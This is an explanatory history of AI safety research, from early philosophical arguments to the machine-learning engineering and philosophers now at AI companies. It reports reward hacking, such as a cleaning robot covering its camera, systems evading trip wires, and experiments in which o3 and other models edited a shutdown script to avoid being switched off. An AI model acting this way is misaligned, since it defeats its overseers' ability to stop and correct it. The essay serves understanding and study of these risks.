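However, the lack of advanced machines explains why the early work was theoretical but not why it was philosophical, since mathematicians can work without data too. Computer scientists could also have run small experiments on badly chosen rewards long before OpenAI's boat-racing experiment, because reinforcement learning was already decades old by then. They would have learned something about how goals go wrong in simple programs, though it would have been hard to tell how much applied to a machine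 smarter than its designers.

### What the philosophers worked out

A better reason is that many of the questions were conceptual. Before anyone could make a superintelligent machine safe, someone had to ask what "intelligent" meant, whether intelligence would make a machine kind, and what it would mean for a machine to want what people want.

Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people could. Those machines would design still better ones, in an "intelligence explosion" that would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Chalmers (2010), a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, broke this argument into separate premises so that critics could see which one they rejected.

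One of those premises is that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. Suppose that each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last, on some imaginary scale. After 50 generations, the machines are about 117 times (1.1⁵⁰) as capable as the first. But if each improvement is only half as large as the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total gain never exceeds about 21%. So even if machines can improve themselves, an explosion doesn't necessarily follow.

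Chalmers presented the argument in Oxford in May 2010. According to the summary in Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010), he planned to discuss how to make a good outcome more likely, whether the resulting systems would be conscious, and whether humans could be among them. His paper also considers what limits designers might put on AI systems to improve the chances of a good outcome.

**The orthogonality thesis.** In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a machine's intelligence puts almost no limit on its final goals, the ones it wants for their own sake. By intelligence he roughly meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A brilliant machine could therefore want nothing except to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom was rejecting a hopeful reply to Good, that a very intelligent machine would also be wise and so would not harm anyone.

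The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs cannot make anyone act without some desire. But Bostrom did not need Hume to be right. Even if some moral facts would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack the ability to understand them fully. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

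Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a machine whose main goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it does not show that engineers are likely to build a machine with a terrible goal.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals are useful for achieving almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on its own survival, because it can't calculate anything once it is off. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, which is the problem that Fallenstein's work on corrigible agents addressed.

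This thesis has exceptions too. For example, an agent might change its own goals if others would trade with it only after seeing that it really valued keeping promises. The thesis was also partly a computer scientist's work. Bostrom credits two earlier papers by Steve Omohundro, who had argued that advanced AI systems would have such tendencies unless someone deliberately counteracted them.

If a machine will not become good by itself, people must decide what goal to give it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A fulfills his request but doesn't help him.

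Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should treat humanity in a similar way. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where those wishes mostly agreed. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If the wishes were too confused to predict, the machine should ask a programmer or shut down safely.

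He was uneasy about publishing the idea. He wrote that arguing about what a Friendly AI should want was "easy, fun, and distracting". He thought it was much harder to specify any goal that an AI could pursue without accidentally killing everyone. An AI trained to make humans smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

The **value-loading problem** is how to get a chosen goal into a machine. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal about which goal to choose, and someone could accept it without knowing how to program it. The orthogonality thesis doesn't solve the problem either, because it implies only that a machine with humane goals is possible. Bostrom noted in 2012 that building one might still be difficult, even for people who knew how to make the machine intelligent. He discussed the problem at length in *Superintelligence* two years later.

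These arguments needed little mathematics and no computers, but they did need careful use of words, which they may not always have got. In Good's argument, intelligence covers everything people can do with their minds, presumably including questioning their own goals, while in Bostrom's it covers mainly planning and prediction. Anyone who uses both arguments has to explain why a machine that can outthink people about everything would never reconsider a goal such as counting sand. Bostrom's best answer is that the machine could understand every criticism of its goal without caring.

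### AI researchers stayed away

Computer scientists had a chance to take up the subject much earlier. In June 1972 ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of intelligent machines. Donald Michie, who ran an AI department in Edinburgh, organised the meeting, and John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", spoke there. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from unpublished papers.

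The group came up with a list of dangers that still looks sensible. People might lose control of systems they could not understand, or lose their freedom by letting machines make decisions for them. Machines might help "political megalomaniacs", and countries might compete ruthlessly to build such machines. Michie even asked the participants, in a questionnaire, about the risk of an eventual takeover.

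But McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate". In a joint statement, the group accepted that the social consequences were growing but recommended no action, because AI needed more time to develop. Michie tried to arrange another meeting in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and failed each time. He increasingly looked to politicians and historians for help.

Powell thinks the claim that it was too early was disingenuous, since the participants had just been speculating freely. She suggests two motives. Michie knew that a report to the British government was about to threaten his funding, and McCarthy expected AI itself to help people choose better policies. This seems a little harsh on McCarthy. Someone can think that a danger is real and that nothing useful can be done about it for decades, and in 1972 no machine was close to human intelligence.

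No philosopher attended, and the only participant from outside computing was a director of the Bank of Scotland. The villa's director wrote that the group badly needed philosophers, political scientists and social anthropologists as well as "computerologists".

AI researchers had not changed their minds much by 2009, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the main American association for AI, brought a panel of leading researchers to Asilomar in California. Most were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and machines escaping human control, but the panel recommended more research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems. Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, later helped organise the Puerto Rico conference.

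Conitzer offers a sympathetic explanation for this caution. AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s promised too much, and when their methods failed on real problems, they lost funding and respect. Their successors learned to avoid anything that sounded like hype. Discussing superintelligence also did little for their careers, because colleagues respected better algorithms for established problems. Conitzer's own introductory course spent a little time on philosophy before moving quickly to material students could use to write programs.

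This is probably the most important reason computer scientists were missing from the early field. It doesn't explain why philosophers were there, because most philosophers ignored AI risk too, and Chalmers's paper was unusual in 2010. A few people became interested, and some of them happened to be philosophers.

### Oxford had jobs to offer

Unlike Good and Michie, Bostrom had an institution that would pay people to think about such questions. According to Sandberg, FHI began with none of the things academic funders look for, but James Martin's gift to Oxford allowed it to start anyway.

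FHI belonged to the philosophy faculty and shared offices for years with a centre for practical ethics. This affected whom it could hire. Academics from outside the institute sat on the panels that appointed its researchers, so candidates needed work those academics could understand. A philosopher with papers on rationality or medical ethics would have been an easier choice than a programmer with an unpublished theory of machine goals. FHI also took on less relevant research, including much of its work on enhancement, to pay its bills.

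In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg, who is not a neutral source, blames slow administration. One of FHI's administrators counted 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it.

Effective altruism came from the same group in Oxford. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, had compared how much different programmes in poor countries improve health for the same money, and found enormous differences. He and William MacAskill used such comparisons to argue that donors should choose causes much more carefully. The movement drew on FHI's work on existential risk, and its way of comparing causes influenced what FHI studied.

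But effective altruism can't explain who came first. Yudkowsky started MIRI in 2000 and FHI opened in 2005, while Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, the movement's first organisation, in 2009. The movement explains the recruits and money that arrived later much better.

### Machine ethics was already a job for ethicists

By 2005 some philosophers were already working with computer scientists on how machines should behave. That year the American AI association held a symposium on machine ethics. According to *Machine ethics*, an encyclopedia article, the publisher of *Moral Machines* (2009) advertised it as the first book on the challenge of building artificial moral agents. In it, Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen compared two methods. A programmer can give a machine moral principles and have it work out what they require, or the machine can learn from examples, much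 as children do. Wallach and Allen thought a good system would probably need both.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built such programs. *Towards Moral Machines*, a published discussion with them, refers to their method of learning ethical principles through dialogue with ethicists. For cases where a patient refuses treatment, the Andersons rated each possible response by how far it satisfied or violated a few duties, such as preventing harm and respecting the patient's choice. Ethicists decided which response was right in several sample cases, and the program searched for a rule that fitted all their answers.

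In this method the computer scientist writes the learning program and the ethicist supplies the right answers. Anyone who thought AI safety meant giving machines good values could easily conclude that it was a job for ethicists too.

Machine ethics probably did more to make philosophers' presence seem normal than to recruit them. Its researchers were mostly interested in robots and software that people might build soon, and few of them worked at MIRI or FHI. Muehlhauser and Helm, both of MIRI, tried to connect machine ethics with AI safety. They warned that a self-improving AI could become too powerful to stop, and that the result would be disastrous if its goals differed from ours. A moral theory that works tolerably well in a care robot might be terrible in such a machine. An AI built to produce as much pleasure as possible, for example, might keep everyone permanently drugged.

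### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, argued in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) that philosophy is only the first of three stages in solving some problems. Philosophers make a vague question clearer, mathematicians then state and solve a precise version, and engineers build something that uses the solution.

His main example is causation. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what, and some thought it impossible without experiments. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that observations alone are sometimes enough.

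For example, suppose two switches, A and B, are each on half the time, independently of each other, and an alarm rings whenever at least one is on. Someone has a long record of all three but doesn't know how they are connected. In the full record, A is on half the time whether B is on or off, so the switches seem unrelated. But if the observer looks only at the times when the alarm was ringing, A is on half the time when B is on and all the time when B is off.

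Two separate causes of the same effect leave this pattern. If the alarm had been controlling the switches, A and B would have been related in the full record but unrelated at times when the alarm was ringing. So the observer can tell which way the influence runs without touching a switch. This conclusion assumes, among other things, that nothing hidden affects both a switch and the alarm. Engineers have since written software that applies the same reasoning to large data sets in seconds.

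Muehlhauser thought most of the problem of Friendly AI was still at the first stage. MIRI's researchers had turned simplified versions of a few parts of the problem, such as how a machine that rewrites itself could keep the same goals, into mathematics. He did not claim they had solved even those parts.

Muehlhauser was particularly worried about the step from philosophy to mathematics, because people can leave something out without noticing. His example was Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and combines their predictions. Some very able people believed this completely solved the problem of how to learn from experience. He thought it fell short for subtle reasons, and that a similar mistake in the first self-improving AI could be fatal.

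Bostrom called the work of deciding what goals a superintelligent machine should have "philosophy with a deadline". If someone builds the machine before that work is done, the answer may come too late. Philosophers normally have no such deadline. They have discussed free will for more than two thousand years, and taking another century would do little harm.

The three stages describe MIRI's aims quite well. MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that the institute would spend a much larger share of its money on research in 2013 and put most of the proceeds from selling the Singularity Summit into a fund for a Friendly AI team. By 2014, Fallenstein, a mathematician, and Soares, a software engineer, were doing research there.

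This is a selective account of progress, though. Muehlhauser chose a problem that mathematicians had already partly solved, and many philosophical questions have never reached the second stage. Engineers often succeed before anyone has a theory. They built useful steam engines long before physicists understood heat well, and deep learning succeeded before anyone could explain why. If AI developed like the steam engine, researchers might learn more about safety from working systems than from finishing the philosophy first.

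### Yampolskiy's objection

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought that the ethicists were working on the wrong problem. He wrote in *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* that attempts to let machines make ethical decisions were misguided. He proposed a new science of safety engineering for AI and challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe, even while improving themselves. Muehlhauser thought the objection important enough to interview him about it for MIRI.

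Part of his case is that moral judgment is not reliable enough to make a machine safe. People disagree about ethics, and even people with good values sometimes do terrible things. A machine that copied human morality perfectly might therefore do the same, and a superintelligent one could do far more damage than any person.

Philosophers can reasonably reply that a reactor's engineers already know what counts as an accident, but it is much less obvious what counts as one for a machine that could change the whole world. As Karnofsky had told MIRI, a proof of safety is no help if the designers chose the wrong values. Yudkowsky's smile-maximising machine might meet its stated requirement perfectly, so someone still has to decide what the requirement should be.

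Yampolskiy came close to conceding this. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, he and Fox called for systems with human-friendly values and safety engineering "based on maximizing for what humans value." To build such a system, engineers would need to know what humans value and what to do when people disagree, which is the question Yudkowsky was trying to answer in 2004.

The reply is strongest against the hope of proving that a superintelligent machine is safe in every respect, and weaker against more modest engineering. A team can test whether an off-switch works, or keep a program on a computer with no outside connection, without a complete theory of human values. Yampolskiy also wanted engineering to supplement philosophical discussion, not end it. He was surely right about that, because by 2014 the field had many arguments about what a safe machine would be like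 but few people who knew how to build one.

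## When did machine-learning engineers take over, and what do philosophers do now?

Machine-learning engineers began to take over AI safety research in 2016, when six researchers published a list of safety problems that people could study on existing systems. A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs on people's judgments instead of a written goal. Engineers now do most of the research. Oxford has closed the Future of Humanity Institute, and MIRI has turned from research to campaigning. Several of the best-known philosophers in the field work for AI companies.

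### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and four colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They thought that extreme scenarios about superintelligence often led to vague speculation, and that there was already plenty to study in ordinary machine learning. Three of the six worked at Google and one at OpenAI. The other two, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had both won grants in Musk's competition.

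They illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes because it earns a reward for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because nobody has time to check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Experiment with a wet mop on an electrical socket |
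| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory chemicals in an office |

Side effects and reward hacking occur because the designer has given the robot the wrong goal. Scalable oversight is difficult because the designer can recognise good work but can check only a little of what the robot does. A robot with the right goal can still do harm while it is learning, or in a place unlike the one where it learned.

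The list is only partly a technical version of the philosophers' concerns, though Roytburg and Miller describe it as one. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that machine-learning researchers had already written a good deal about exploration and distributional shift. They found much less earlier work on badly chosen goals, where the debt to Bostrom and MIRI is clearer. They credited MIRI with studying some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level" but noted that it had done little on modern machine learning.

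### Reward hacking as philosophy and as engineering

The philosophical version of reward hacking is Yudkowsky's machine that fills the solar system with smiley faces. A sufficiently clever machine will find the easiest way to satisfy its stated goal, and its designers may discover the mistake too late to correct it. Nobody could test this because no such machine existed.

The engineering version is simple enough to program. Suppose the robot earns one point for every minute in which its camera shows no mess, and it works for 100 minutes. If it spends 40 minutes cleaning, it earns 60 points. If it covers the camera immediately, it earns 100. A program trained on these rewards will learn to cover the camera, and a researcher can measure how quickly this happens and try to prevent it.

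One possible remedy is to cap the reward. But if the robot can earn at most 50 points, it can still get all 50 by covering the camera, which takes less effort than cleaning. Another remedy is to use several measures of cleanliness, since it is harder to cheat on all of them. This fails if one trick fools every measure.

Amodei and colleagues argued that such failures have general causes and aren't just individual designers' carelessness. For example, robots that use more bleach may usually leave cleaner offices, but if a manager rewards them for using bleach, they may pour it down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Real systems had already found surprising shortcuts. When researchers used an algorithm modelled on evolution to design a timekeeping circuit, it produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

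They also proposed trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone. A system that exploits one sets off an alarm and is stopped. Tallinn had asked MIRI for something similar in 2011. But a capable system might recognise the trip wire, avoid it and do harm somewhere less obvious. The main limit of the engineering version is that researchers can study only the cheating they can detect, while the philosophers worried most about a machine clever enough to hide it.

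DeepMind researchers soon turned several of these problems into simple games on a grid. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), they tested two standard learning algorithms, which became good at earning the visible reward but failed when that reward differed from what the designers wanted. The researchers expected this, because neither algorithm was given any information about the difference. The games were more useful as a common test on which anyone could try a proposed remedy.

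### How to teach a goal nobody can write down

The value-loading problem, how to get a chosen goal into a machine, had been one of the philosophers' main concerns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to explain why the problem mattered. Their method lets people teach a machine a goal that they can recognise but can't define.

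One of their examples was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip and nothing else, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and choose the better one. The training works as follows:

1. The robot moves, at first almost randomly, and the computer records it.
2. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The person can also call them equal or skip the pair.
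3. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the kind of clip the person prefers.
4. The robot learns by trial and error to earn high scores from the predictor. It produces new clips, the person compares some of them, and the process continues.

The third step uses a formula much like the one behind chess ratings. If the predictor gives clip A a total score of *a* and clip B a total score of *b*, the estimated probability that the person will prefer A is

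e^a / (e^a + e^b).

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predicted probability that the person will choose A is about 73%. If the person chooses B, training adjusts the network to raise B's score relative to A's. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

The robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. In other simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons gave results nearly as good as training with the correct reward formula. The video games were harder. After 5,500 comparisons, programs did well on some games, but one never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

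It was also cheap. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, and that the computing for a game cost about $25.

People had to keep giving feedback. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons for the game *Pong* at the start, the predictor learned only part of the goal. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept the ball in play endlessly. This was reward hacking again, but the program was exploiting a mistake in what the predictor had learned from people rather than in a formula someone had written.

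The method solved a narrower problem than Yudkowsky's. He wanted a machine to work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more and thought faster. The contractors in this experiment usually answered in three to five seconds, so their answers showed what they liked at a glance. Such quick judgments are enough to teach a backflip but not to decide how a powerful machine should treat everyone.

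Companies later used the same approach to train chatbots, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. This works less well when raters can't tell which answer is better. For instance, a rater may prefer a confident medical explanation to a correct one, and the chatbot will then learn to sound confident. Scalable oversight, one of the five problems of 2016, therefore became more important as the models improved.

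Researchers have tried to help the raters. In debate, two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person judges the result. In constitutional AI, a model evaluates answers against written principles, which replaces some of the human comparisons. Writing those principles later became a job for philosophers.

### Who does the research now?

In 2022 about 400 people worked full time on AI safety, 300 of them on technical research. By September 2025 the total was about 1,100, including 600 technical researchers. These rough estimates come from a list of organisations in the field. The table groups the 2025 technical staff by their organisation's main type of work.

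| Type of work | Full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability: finding out what happens inside a model | 122 |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| Security | 21 |
| Mathematical theory | 12 |
| AI control | 11 |
| Mixed or other | 247 |
| Total | 624 |

Eight of the 12 theorists work on what MIRI called agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason and choose. This subject once dominated the field but now occupies about 1% of its technical staff. Before 2024, MIRI alone had about ten technical researchers.

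The other figures are less reliable. The compiler gave each organisation one category, so all 40 people listed at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, though Anthropic does many other kinds of safety work. One organisation appears twice. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that the list left out many Chinese groups. The list gives people's research areas but leaves out what they studied, so we can't use it to count the philosophers.

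Safety researchers at the AI companies are even harder to count. The list gives OpenAI 15, but other reports put its safety team at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted 373 safety staff at four companies, or about 3.4% of their employees. These counts depend heavily on whether people who remove abusive content or write policy are included as safety researchers.

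Conference papers give a much larger number. Roytburg and Miller identified 9,634 people who had published on AI safety, but not on AI ethics, at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most are probably not full-time safety researchers, since one relevant paper was enough to be counted and the search terms were broad. Still, MIRI was once pleased to have a handful of safety papers, and machine-learning conferences now publish hundreds a year.

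Much of the companies' research builds on work from 2016 and 2017. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. Only three were about whether models seek power, one was about creating a deceptive model to study it, and none was about controlling a model that its developers don't trust.

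Companies have a commercial reason to choose these subjects. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot safer, but also more helpful and less likely to insult customers. Delaney and colleagues doubted that companies would have as much reason to study deceptive models, and thought this research might need outside money. Their count excludes unpublished work and is now more than two years old.

The companies also keep reorganising their safety teams. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice-president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The merger could give safety researchers more influence over models still in development, but it could also make it harder for them to object to a colleague's project.

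### What the engineers kept

The engineers kept the idea that a machine can follow its instructions exactly and still do something terrible. They also kept the off-switch problem. One of DeepMind's grid games tests whether people can interrupt a program, and it draws on the method Stuart Armstrong of FHI worked out with Musk's money.

AI safety researchers mostly gave up hope of proving a superintelligent machine safe before anyone built it. Modern models have billions of adjustable numbers that nobody set by hand, and researchers have no precise definition of "safe" for them. Tests can find faults in such a model but can't show that it has none.

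Some of the engineering still involves philosophy. Suppose an engineer wants to penalise the cleaning robot for changing anything unnecessarily. If the penalty applies to every change in the room, the robot can reduce it by stopping people from moving things. The engineer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But if the robot is carrying a heavy box, "doing nothing" might mean dropping it. Philosophers have long argued about the difference between causing harm and allowing it, and the engineer has to choose an answer before the program will run.

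### Do machines resist being switched off?

Researchers can now test Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of the small non-profit Palisade Research tested it in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*.

They gave each model a series of easy math problems on a computer it could control. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the work unfinished, or find and change the file containing the shutdown program.

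In an early version of the test, OpenAI's o3 model disabled the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When it was told to allow itself to be shut down, it still disabled the program in 7 of 100. The researchers later ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models almost never interfered, but others often did. With one form of the instructions, the rate reached 97%, even though the researchers had explicitly told the model not to interfere.

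The main objection is that the instructions conflicted, since the model had to finish the problems and also accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it clearly that accepting shutdown was more important than finishing. Gemini stopped interfering, and so did o3. They concluded that the models had been confused about their priorities and were not trying to survive.

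This reply works against the claim that the models feared death, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on that claim. He predicted that a machine would resist shutdown in order to finish its task, and some of the models behaved as if they were doing that. The experiment can't show that they reasoned this way. Training had rewarded them for completing tasks despite obstacles, and they may have treated the shutdown program as another obstacle. Clear instructions stopped the behaviour, so the result is only weak evidence that a model would resist people who had plainly told it to stop.

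### Have language models solved the problem of values?

Early writers on AI safety often stressed how hard it would be to tell a machine what people value. A language model can now read Yudkowsky's story about Fred and the two boxes and explain that Fred really wants the diamond.

Matthew Barnett argued in a 2023 LessWrong post that GPT-4's ability to judge outcomes should change people's minds about how hard alignment is. Someone can describe a plan to GPT-4, ask whether the result would be acceptable, and get roughly the answer a sensible person would give. He thought MIRI's writers had expected a system that could do this to be very hard to build. If so, part of the alignment problem was easier than they thought.

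Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that Barnett had misread them. They had always expected a superintelligent machine to understand human values, since it would need to understand people to predict them. The difficulty was getting the machine to care about those values. A con artist may understand a victim's wishes perfectly and use that knowledge against them.

Barnett answered that people already have a program that can judge outcomes, and that they can use it to train other systems before anyone builds something much more powerful. He said he was not talking about what a superintelligent machine would know.

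Barnett has the better case about the early writing. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought specifying even a safe goal would be very hard, and a model that can recognise a bad outcome is real progress on that. But a model that judges ordinary questions well may fail when another system searches for its mistakes. The *Pong* program found a gap in what its reward predictor had learned, and Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that any learned reward might have such gaps. So language models have weakened the fear that nobody could describe human values to a machine, but a machine might still pursue other goals.

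### What happened to MIRI and FHI?

In 2020 MIRI reported that a research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it would put policy and public communication before research. MIRI had originally set out to build a superhuman AI, but its leaders now thought that alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed before someone built a dangerously powerful machine, and that governments therefore had to agree to stop its development. MIRI's agent foundations researchers left that year, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

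Many technical researchers reject that conclusion. Redwood Research, for example, works on AI control, which, if it succeeds, might let companies use even unaligned models to help with the remaining research. MIRI's leaders doubt that people could control a much more intelligent machine for long enough. The disagreement is partly about how quickly AI will improve, which no experiment on today's models can settle.

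FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its final statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had frozen the institute's hiring in 2020. Oxford gave a vaguer explanation, saying that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided to close the institute as a result. It praised FHI's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere at Oxford to continue the work.

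Oxford did not explain the hiring freeze in its statement, so the only detailed public account is the other side's complaint. A lack of donors was probably not the cause, since Coefficient Giving had supported FHI generously. Some of FHI's work continued at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI, left Oxford in 2021 and had about 40 staff by 2025.

### Philosophers at AI companies

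AI companies employed philosophers long before chatbots. Cycorp, a Texas company that tried to write down human common sense in formal logic, hired them as "ontological engineers". Tim O'Keefe, a specialist in ancient philosophy, worked there for a year after his doctorate. He recalled in a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) that the company mainly cared whether he could express chains of reasoning in logic.

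AI companies now want philosophers' help with how their models should behave. Daily Nous lists Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic. Harvey Lederman of the University of Texas announced in July 2026 that he was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character", while continuing to teach at New York University. Daily Nous also lists Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Arianna Manzini, Julia Haas and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote *AI Safety for Everyone*, at Google DeepMind. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* adds Henry Shevlin.

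AI companies seem to be hiring more philosophers. In April, Google DeepMind advertised a job titled "Philosopher", according to Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters*. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of them, according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). Philosophers are still a small part of that large company. One doctoral student in AI ethics complained to Daily Nous that most jobs at AI companies required programming skills he did not have.

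In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should think and behave. Askell was its main author, and Carlsmith wrote parts of it. Carlsmith previously worked at Coefficient Giving, where he divided the argument that there is a risk of AI takeover into six premises and estimated a probability for each. Multiplying the probabilities gave about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%.

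An earlier constitution, from 2023, was a list of principles. The new one addresses the model directly and explains the reasons for its principles. The University of Dundee, where Askell once studied, calls this an Aristotelian approach that depends on an empirical bet that a model will handle unforeseen cases better if it understands the reason for a rule. For example, a model that simply learned to give every distressed user the same list of support services might recite it even to someone who needed a different kind of help.

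This is the distributional shift problem from 2016, and explaining the reasons for rules is a philosopher's answer to it. Engineers can test that answer by training one model on bare rules and another on rules with reasons, then comparing them on unfamiliar cases. But a model that acts on reasons may also produce a clever argument for ignoring a rule. The constitution therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Under the constitution, Claude should also give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, which is close to what MIRI's researchers meant by a corrigible agent.

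Gabriel argued in a 2020 paper that people should look for principles they could accept as fair, rather than for the one true morality to put into a machine, because they disagree about ethics. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which he wrote with a large group of colleagues, applied this to assistants that act on a user's behalf. An assistant might put its user's interests ahead of everyone else's, or its developer's ahead of the user's. The paper also used the five problems from 2016, so by then philosophers were borrowing from the engineers.

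**AI welfare.** Some philosophers study whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that people ought to respect. Their concern is that people might harm AI systems, whereas AI safety usually deals with harm to people. Robert Long runs Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the question, and Patrick Butlin works there. Geoff Keeling studies it at Google. In 2023 Butlin, Long and colleagues listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a system's ability to monitor its own perceptions, and checked several AI systems for them. They found no strong candidate for consciousness, but no obvious technical barrier to building a conscious system. Their results are only as reliable as the theories, which disagree with one another.

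Other philosophers do more routine work. Samuel Elgin, who knows nothing about the programming, told Daily Nous that he gives models moral dilemmas, presses them on the weak points in their answers, and reports to the company on how well they reasoned.

Critics suspect that companies hire philosophers partly for show, which The Week calls "ethics-washing". Sam Altman claimed that OpenAI employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" while designing ChatGPT's rules, but Daily Nous and its readers could name only one philosopher who had worked there on AI safety, Daniel Kokotajlo, and he had left. The hundreds were probably people OpenAI consulted briefly.

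The charge is weaker against Anthropic's constitution, because the company uses it to train its models and anyone can read it. The philosophers who wrote it, though, work for the company whose product it describes. In 2005, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had little influence over AI developers, but no developer could fire them.

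## Why did social scientists and safety engineers arrive late?

Few AI safety researchers asked social scientists for help before 2019, and experiments on people are still much slower and more expensive than experiments on software. Many social scientists who worried about AI joined AI ethics, which has little contact with AI safety. Safety engineers had been studying dangerous software for decades, but mostly in industries such as aviation, where regulators require it.

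### Irving and Askell's argument

A simulated robot trained on people's comparisons of video clips can learn only what those people prefer. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that this made human psychology part of the alignment problem. People have biases, know little about most subjects, and may answer differently if someone rewords the question. A better learning algorithm would copy their mistakes more accurately. Finding out how serious these mistakes were required experiments on people, which most AI safety researchers had no training to run. A few earlier safety projects had addressed human psychology, such as Owain Evans's models of procrastination.

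Irving and Askell concentrated on debate, in which a person judges two AI systems' arguments. Irving had proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. For example, someone asks where to go on holiday, and one system suggests Alaska while the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and wins. The traveller could judge the debate by following the argument, without knowing anything about passports.

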